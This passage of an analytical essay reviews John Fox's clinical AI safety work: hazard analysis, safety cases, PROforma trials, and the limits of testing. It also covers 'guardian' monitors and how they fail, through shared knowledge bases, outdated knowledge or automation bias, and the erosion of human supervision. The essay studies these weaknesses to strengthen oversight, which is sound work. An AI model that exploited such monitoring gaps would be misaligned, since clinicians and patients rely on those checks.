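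That work follows a "safety life cycle", separate from ordinary quality control. The developers carry out a full HAZOP, and the design must deal with each hazard they find. They then test whether it does. In the asthma example, the hazard might be a recommendation made before the oxygen reading arrives. The developers could make the reading mandatory, except when waiting is more dangerous, and test the program on patients whose reading is missing.

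The safety case records how the developers searched for hazards, what they changed and why they think the changes are enough. Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to open a summary of it from within the application and obtain the full version on request. Fox and Khan's *From decision support systems to autonomous agents* later suggested that every knowledge base in a public library of medical software might need a safety case. *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management* (2001) reports that the team behind ATHENA, a system for treating high blood pressure, likewise categorised possible errors in deployment.

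Testing cannot rule out misuse or unexpected situations, so Fox and Thomson added safeguards that apply while the system is in use. Developers can restrict access to doctors whose registration they have verified, or to organisations under contract. They can also keep two audit trails, like an aircraft's black box. One records patient data and clinical decisions, and the other records the software's internal operations and the time of each. If a patient comes to harm, investigators can use these records to trace the cause, something Fox had wanted since his 1990 editorial.

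Fox and Thomson did not expect every developer to do everything on the list. They adopted the principle, used in the power and aerospace industries, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers should keep reducing risk as long as the effort is proportionate to the danger. Without that limit, a company could spend endlessly for smaller and smaller gains. They acknowledged that "reasonable" is vague, and tried to make it more definite with the four levels.

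### Hazards that nobody listed

Any process that starts with a list of hazards favours the ones people already know about. McInerney, Scott and Johnson (2021) raise this objection to European rules for medical devices in *Are Regulations Safe?*. They had built a tool that estimates the risk of six cancers from the records of British family doctors. The tool shows its scores at the start of a consultation and suggests a referral if any score is above 5 per cent. It is in the lowest risk class because it is not intended to diagnose or choose a treatment itself, though its scores can influence whether a doctor refers a patient.

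Under those rules, a device falls into the lowest class unless a specific rule identifies it as dangerous, and the manufacturer classifies it. McInerney and colleagues object that this default treats unknown hazards as harmless. They describe health care as a complex system in which people and technologies interact unpredictably, so some harms will emerge only in use.

Fox and Thomson's level 4 has the same weakness. An application qualifies for level 4 if its developers find no consequences for illness or death, and they look for these at the start, before anyone has used the application. McInerney and colleagues recommend that an independent body review devices that no rule has classified. An outside check on level 4 would be an obvious addition to Fox and Thomson's scheme.

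The RED approach handles interactions better. McInerney and colleagues complain that the European rules classify devices separately even when people will use them together. Fox and Khan imagine an elderly woman with diabetes and high blood pressure who develops breathing problems. Before her doctor starts a standard asthma pathway, software searches the pathway's knowledge base for conflicts with her existing treatments, which it can do even if nobody foresaw her combination of illnesses.

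But such a search can find only conflicts between recorded effects. Audit trails and user reports are more useful than rules for detecting side effects that medicine has not yet discovered, because they let people notice a pattern after the first cases. This means accepting some harm before anyone understands its cause. Fox thought the problem would get worse with more general systems. In 2014 he expected standard methods such as HAZOP to work for simple hospital robots, but saw no convincing reason to think that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a "clinical super-intelligence".

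### Who will pay for the safety work?

Rigorous methods are expensive, and Fox and Thomson conceded that this could discourage companies from developing clinical products at all. Formal specification and verification are difficult, and few people have the skills. Proportionate effort is a sensible rule for how much safety work a company should do, but it does not give the company a reason to do it.

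Fox and Thomson hoped that the law would give suppliers a reason to adopt a safety process. They worked informally with risk managers at Cancer Research UK and independent legal advisers. Although there was no case law at the time, they concluded that a court would almost certainly hold that a supplier has a duty of care to patients and clinicians. Many products relied on disclaimers, but the legal advice suggested that these would offer limited protection. A documented safety process could therefore help a company show that it had not been negligent.

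Insurance weakens that incentive. McInerney and colleagues point out that a company with enough money can absorb the cost of rare accidents while its product makes money. They contrast drivers' insurance premiums, which pay for accidents, with speed limits, which help prevent them.

Fox's experience supports the objection. He told Muehlhauser that he had naively expected AI developers to accept a duty of care, as drug companies do. Companies selling tools based on AI research had instead concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and safety had taken "a back seat". Testing also threatens sales, because it may show that a product works less well than its maker says.

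He concluded that AI would probably need regulation like that for drugs. McInerney and colleagues also want stronger oversight, but they doubt that long drug-style evaluations suit software that changes quickly. They prefer gradual approval, with checks as use expands. On either view, Fox and Thomson's process needs outside enforcement to become normal practice.

### When the guardian is wrong

A guardian can miss a hazard when its own knowledge is incomplete. If the drug database does not record gentamicin's effect on the kidneys, the fourth condition of the aggravation rule fails and the guardian raises no objection, just as it would raise none to a harmless drug. The doctor cannot tell whether the guardian ruled out the danger or lacked the fact it needed. The same thing happens with an unrecorded penicillin allergy if the guardian reads the same patient record as the system it is watching.

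A guardian with outdated knowledge might also do harm by objecting to the treatment a patient needs. Fox and Thomson note that research often shows past clinical practices to be ineffective or even hazardous. The doctor can ignore a guardian that only warns, but one that can intervene becomes another source of hazards, and developers should include it in the HAZOP.

A guardian should therefore draw on a different source of medical knowledge from the main system where possible, since one error in a shared database can make both fail. It should also give reasons for its objections rather than simply refuse, so that a doctor can dispute a claim such as supposed kidney damage. The guardian needs Fox and Thomson's methods for controlling the quality of medical knowledge as much as the main system does, including peer review, standard test cases and an easy way for users to report problems.

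All of this still relies on a doctor who is able and willing to disagree. Fox warned in 2014 that AI could deskill the professionals who have final responsibility for patients, and a doctor who trusts the guardian may stop looking for what it misses. The doctor may also no longer be involved at all. Fox and Khan write that a PROforma application can go from advising to acting with little more than a "flick of a switch", and they expect financial pressure to do this if unsupervised systems appear effective and safe. The knowledge base would not change, but developers would have to redo any hazard analysis that assumed a doctor would check each recommendation.

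## Reviews, clinical trials and later standing

Mar Marcos reviewed Fox and Das's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2003. Herbert Simon, who was famous, wrote the foreword, and Fox mentioned it when he advertised the book to other researchers. Fox had once worked under Simon, so the foreword hardly counts as an independent assessment.

A series of trials of software written in PROforma is a better guide to whether the method works. In 2006 Fox and colleagues summarised the trials and reported that all eight studies with numerical results favoured the software.

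### Trials on simulated patients

Three of the trials had much the same design. Doctors worked through simulated patients, some with the software's advice and some without, and the researchers compared their choices with an agreed standard.

The CAPSULE program suggests drugs to family doctors for common conditions. Walton, Gierl and Yudkin (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, tested three versions on 42 doctors and 36 cases. The control version listed drugs alphabetically, and the typical doctor using it ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug in 50 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 36 per cent when the program put its recommended drugs at the top, and to 35 per cent when it also gave reasons.

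So the reasons made almost no difference, and 40 per cent of the doctors did not look at them. This weakens the case for PROforma, because one of its main advantages is meant to be that doctors can read and dispute the arguments. The arguments may still have helped the program rank the drugs. Fox and colleagues reported that CAPSULE improved decision accuracy by about 30 per cent, which seems to be the relative fall from 50 to 35. Agreement with expert recommendations rose by much less, from a score of 6.0 to 6.7 with full support.

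The LISA software advises on weekly chemotherapy doses for children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. In *LISA*, Bury, Hurt and colleagues (2005) asked 36 clinicians to choose doses for eight simulated cases each, four with the software and four without. The clinicians made 54 wrong prescriptions out of 144 without LISA and none out of 144 with it. Novices decided faster with the software, but experts took longer.

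Fox and colleagues describe this as a fall in deviations from the trial protocol from 37 per cent to zero, and call the result only indicative because the cases were retrospective. "Zero" is slightly too strong, since clinicians deliberately overrode the protocol seven times with LISA and six times without it. The overrides are a weak but good sign, because they suggest the clinicians were still using their own judgement.

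The trial most relevant to safety tested TADS, which helps doctors assess women with possible breast cancer. It covers four linked decisions: what the patient's genetic risk is, which scans to order, what kind of biopsy to do, and whether to refer or discharge her. For *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (2006), Patkar, Hurt and colleagues recruited 24 breast clinicians from British hospitals. Each clinician took five patients described on paper through all four decisions with TADS and another five without it, making 120 "patient journeys" with TADS and 120 without.

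Sixty journeys without TADS included at least one departure from the guidelines, compared with 16 journeys with TADS. Most departures were minor, such as an unnecessary referral. But potentially critical errors, such as failing to repeat an inconclusive biopsy, occurred in one journey with TADS and 16 without. In ten of the 16 without TADS, the patient had gone home by the end, so colleagues would probably not have caught the mistake.

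These are large differences, but the design favoured the software. A panel of four consultants decided which answers were correct, and TADS's recommendations already matched the panel's on every decision in the test cases, so a doctor who accepted them all would have had a perfect score. The trial therefore measured how much better doctors do when a computer shows them the approved answer. This is useful to know, since doctors often fail to follow paper guidelines, but the trial did not test whether the software can work out the right answer for a new patient.

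Fox and colleagues wanted to extend this kind of support to all of breast cancer care, where they counted about 65 decisions at which an error could harm the patient or make treatment less effective. If doctors have an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each decision, the chance of error-free care is 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52 per cent. If the chance of error is 5 per cent, the chance of error-free care is less than 4 per cent.

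The same arithmetic makes the TADS result look less comfortable. With the software, 104 of 120 journeys through four decisions were free of deviations. At that rate, only about a tenth of patients would get through 65 decisions without one:

(104 / 120)^(65/4) ≈ 0.10

This figure is rough because Patkar and colleagues deliberately chose more varied cases than a normal clinic would see, and most of the remaining deviations were minor.

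Only one trial in the 2006 summary measured the health of real patients. It involved Retrogram, a commercial program that advises on HIV drugs, and Fox and colleagues called it the most definitive trial of a PROforma application so far. *Clinical utility of HIV-1 genotyping and expert advice* (2002) reports on 326 patients whose treatment was failing. Researchers randomly chose some of them for a genetic test of their virus, which Retrogram interpreted. After 24 weeks, 48.5 per cent of the tested patients had reached a low level of virus, compared with 36.2 per cent of the others.

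But no group had the test without the software, so the trial cannot separate the value of Retrogram from the value of the test. The trial also compared patients with and without "expert advice", but this advice came from a human committee. Fox and colleagues still credited Retrogram with a benefit beyond that of the genetic information.

### Eight out of eight

Fox and colleagues argued that the results could hardly be luck. If each study were equally likely to go either way, the probability of eight positive results would be 0.5⁸ = 0.0039, or 1 in 256. The assumption of equal odds is implausible, because showing doctors the answers that researchers will later mark as correct is much more likely to raise their scores than to lower them, even if the answers are bad medical advice.

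Comparing PROforma with other decision support systems is more informative. Fox and colleagues cite a review by Garg and colleagues in which 62 of 97 studies (64 per cent) found that the software improved practitioners' performance. PROforma's eight successes in a row are still fairly impressive by this standard, because a typical system would have only about a 3 per cent chance (0.64⁸) of achieving them.

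However, both calculations assume that the studies are independent and that none are missing. Fox's group was involved in most of them, and several shared a design, so a flaw in that design could bias them all in the same direction. Missing studies could matter even more. If there had been twelve studies, each with an even chance of success, and only the successful ones reached the summary, it would include eight or more successes about 19 per cent of the time. Unsuccessful studies could be missing without anyone hiding them, since a disappointing prototype may never reach a formal trial.

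It is also unclear which eight studies Fox and colleagues meant. They describe evaluations of seven clinical programs, plus a computer simulation of referrals between clinics, and may have counted one program twice. For REACT, a tool for planning the care of people at genetic risk, they give figures only for users' opinions. Seven of eight geneticists were sceptical at first, and seven strongly supported it after using it in a scenario with actors.

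In *Delivering clinical decision support services* (2010), Fox, Glasspool and colleagues sorted most of the trials in Garg's review by what the software did. Of 41 systems for monitoring, alerts and reminders, 30 showed significant benefits. Only two of the seven systems that helped doctors frame and make decisions did, which makes the perfect record of PROforma, designed for that purpose, more surprising. Fox and his co-authors took the optimistic view that developers were still learning how to build these more sophisticated systems. PROforma may have been unusually good at a hard task, or its trials may have been easier to pass than most, and trials in which the software already has the approved answers cannot show which explanation is right.

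### Why the trials did not test hazard management

Watchdogs, guardians and general safety rules matter most when the main system's advice is wrong or the patient's record is incomplete. In the TADS trial the advice was right by the panel's standard and the records were complete, so a guardian would rarely have needed to intervene. The trial also could not detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, because a doctor who always did this would have done very well.

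To test the safety mechanisms, researchers would have to plant faults, such as deleting a penicillin allergy from a record, entering another patient's blood count, or leaving an outdated drug interaction in the knowledge base. Some doctors would use the software with a guardian and others without one. The researchers would then count the hazards each group missed, the false alarms, and the correct warnings that doctors dismissed. Fox and colleagues' summary includes no trial of this kind.

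Ordinary trials are also too small to find rare errors. LISA's record of no errors in 144 prescriptions sounds conclusive, but an error rate of 2 per cent would still produce such a record about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.02)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05

For a child whose dose changes weekly, a 2 per cent error rate means about one wrong dose a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive error-free prescriptions, and more if the same few doctors wrote them all. This is a good argument for the approach in *Safe and Sound*, because if testing cannot find the rare disasters, somebody has to look for them by thinking about what could go wrong.

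Medical AI in general still has this gap. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a review of 17 studies of conversational agents in health care, only one of which reported patient-safety outcomes. It also warns that an AI system that beats people in bench tests may not be safe or effective in practice.

### Commercial use and Fox's warnings

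By 2010, according to Fox, Glasspool and their co-authors, the commercial version of PROforma supported a national programme in New Zealand and a service for patients of NHS Direct, the British health advice line. But customers who bought the decision support did not necessarily get the safety methods with it. Fox told Muehlhauser in 2014 that his attempts to get active safety management into commercial systems had not gained enough "traction". He called this a serious concern and "unfinished business".

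By then Fox was also worried that human supervision could easily disappear. In an article from around 2010, he described MATE, a system used in meetings about breast cancer patients at the Royal Free Hospital in London. MATE summarised each patient's data and helped with most of the decisions, but the clinical team remained responsible for all of them. The reasons for this were professional and ethical rather than technical, since MATE too could easily have been set to run alone. Such meetings are an obvious place to save money, because they occupy many highly paid people. Fox compared MATE to automatic landing systems, which once seemed outrageous and now land aircraft in conditions that human pilots might not manage.

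Fox thought that the usual principles of medical ethics would not be enough for such a system. He thought it should also be able to give an understandable reason for every recommendation, let users change its assumptions and goals, and adapt safely when they do. The requirement to adapt safely is hard to meet because a doctor who changes a goal halfway through a treatment may invalidate safety checks that the software has already made.

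In the 2014 interview Fox also discussed AI outside medicine. Besides calling for regulation like that for drugs, he said it might be impossible even in principle to guarantee that a general AI is safe. He pointed out that quite a few boilers exploded before steam engines had governors. He complained that most AI professionals regarded safety either as irrelevant to interesting science or as science fiction.

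### Resemblance and influence

That last complaint is out of date, at least for the largest companies. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, as well as reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Fox and Thomson wanted safety cases from developers of clinical software in 2003. The halting system performs part of a guardian's function, though a guardian would also have to detect the danger.

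Clinical AI provides a closer match. The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned what to recommend through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn a numerical reward. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, from Imperial College London and the University of York, defined four clinical hazards as part of assessing the system's safety. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study plan, takes a similar approach. Its researchers will analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements for the AI and its user interface, and test the system in simulation. These steps are close to the safety life cycle that Fox and Thomson proposed.

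None of this shows that anyone got the idea from Fox and Das. Fox and Thomson had borrowed HAZOP and the principle of proportionate risk reduction from older safety-critical industries, and York's engineers could have used the same sources, which would explain the resemblance well enough.

ATHENA, the high blood pressure system, is an early example of the same thing. Its developers published *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management* in 2001, a year after the book, and designed features to minimise the errors they had listed. But they had built ATHENA on a different architecture, EON, and presented the safety work as a response to the Institute of Medicine's report on medical error.

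The book's influence is easiest to document in PROforma and the work of Fox's own collaborators. Patkar and colleagues cite the book for the language they used to build TADS. A later project with partners from Oxford, Edinburgh, Imperial College and University College London took the name *Safe and Sound*, and MATE used the same technology.

The book also predates the usual name for its subject, "AI safety". According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy coined the term in 2010 as short for "artificial intelligence safety engineering". The same paper traces "safe AI" to a 1995 article by M. Rodd, and Fox had already published on the safety of expert systems by then. Whether the book counts as AI safety depends partly on the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses an "Engineering Conception", under which work belongs to the field to the extent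 that it applies safety engineering methods to AI. *Safe and Sound* fits that conception very well, but its early date does not show that it influenced the field.

### When the behaviour is learned

The biggest difference between the book's systems and most current AI is that people wrote the rules in PROforma programs. If an engineer discovers that an asthma program gives too little weight to a low oxygen reading, she can find the argument responsible, change it and see what else depends on it. A trained neural network usually has no corresponding line to edit. Its developers can retrain it, change what the training rewards, or block certain outputs. Retraining may also change other behaviour, so they have to repeat their tests.

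Formal specification is therefore less useful for learned systems. Developers can specify the properties they want, but most of the evidence that a system has them comes from testing, and LISA's 144 prescriptions illustrate the limits of testing. In 2025 the National Academies were still setting out a research agenda for machine learning in safety-critical applications.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes two ways of assuring such systems. Some researchers concentrate on the AI component and build a case that it is robust, interpretable and able to cope with new data. Others begin with a classical hazard analysis, often an adapted HAZOP, and derive safety requirements from it. According to the paper, the first approach does not fully address how doctors and the AI interact. Fox would probably have agreed, given his worries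 about deskilling.

Hazard analysis carries over best to learned systems, because it starts with the patient. An oxygen reading from the wrong person is dangerous whether the advice comes from rules or from a network. The RED team's safety rules could also still be useful for checking a learned system. The rule about aggravating side effects applies no matter who or what proposed the gentamicin, as long as the proposal names the drug and the knowledge base records its effects. Checking is harder if the AI gives its advice in ordinary prose, because another program then has to work out what the advice is and may get it wrong.

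The arguments PROforma displays are the ones it used to reach its recommendation. A learned system may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so Fox's demand for an understandable rationale is harder to meet for such a system. But the CAPSULE trial suggests that even a good explanation offers limited protection, since many doctors may never read it.

### Removing the doctor in stages

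Fox's worry about unsupervised systems now applies to real practice. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a Becker's Hospital Review article from that month, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

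This is more careful than introducing the AI all at once, but the numbers are small. If the doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable here, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, but it would be far too high for chemotherapy. The Utah pilot is a reasonable example of Fox and Thomson's principle that safety work should be proportionate to the danger, whether or not the principle influenced it.

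*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial about AI agents in medicine, concludes that current studies may justify supervised use in selected settings but not autonomous prescribing. It calls for oversight by pharmacists, validation at each site, and clear responsibility for the results. It also points out that prescribing continues after the drug is chosen, because the patient needs monitoring and the treatment may have to change or stop. A review of only the initial prescription would miss a problem that appears a month later.
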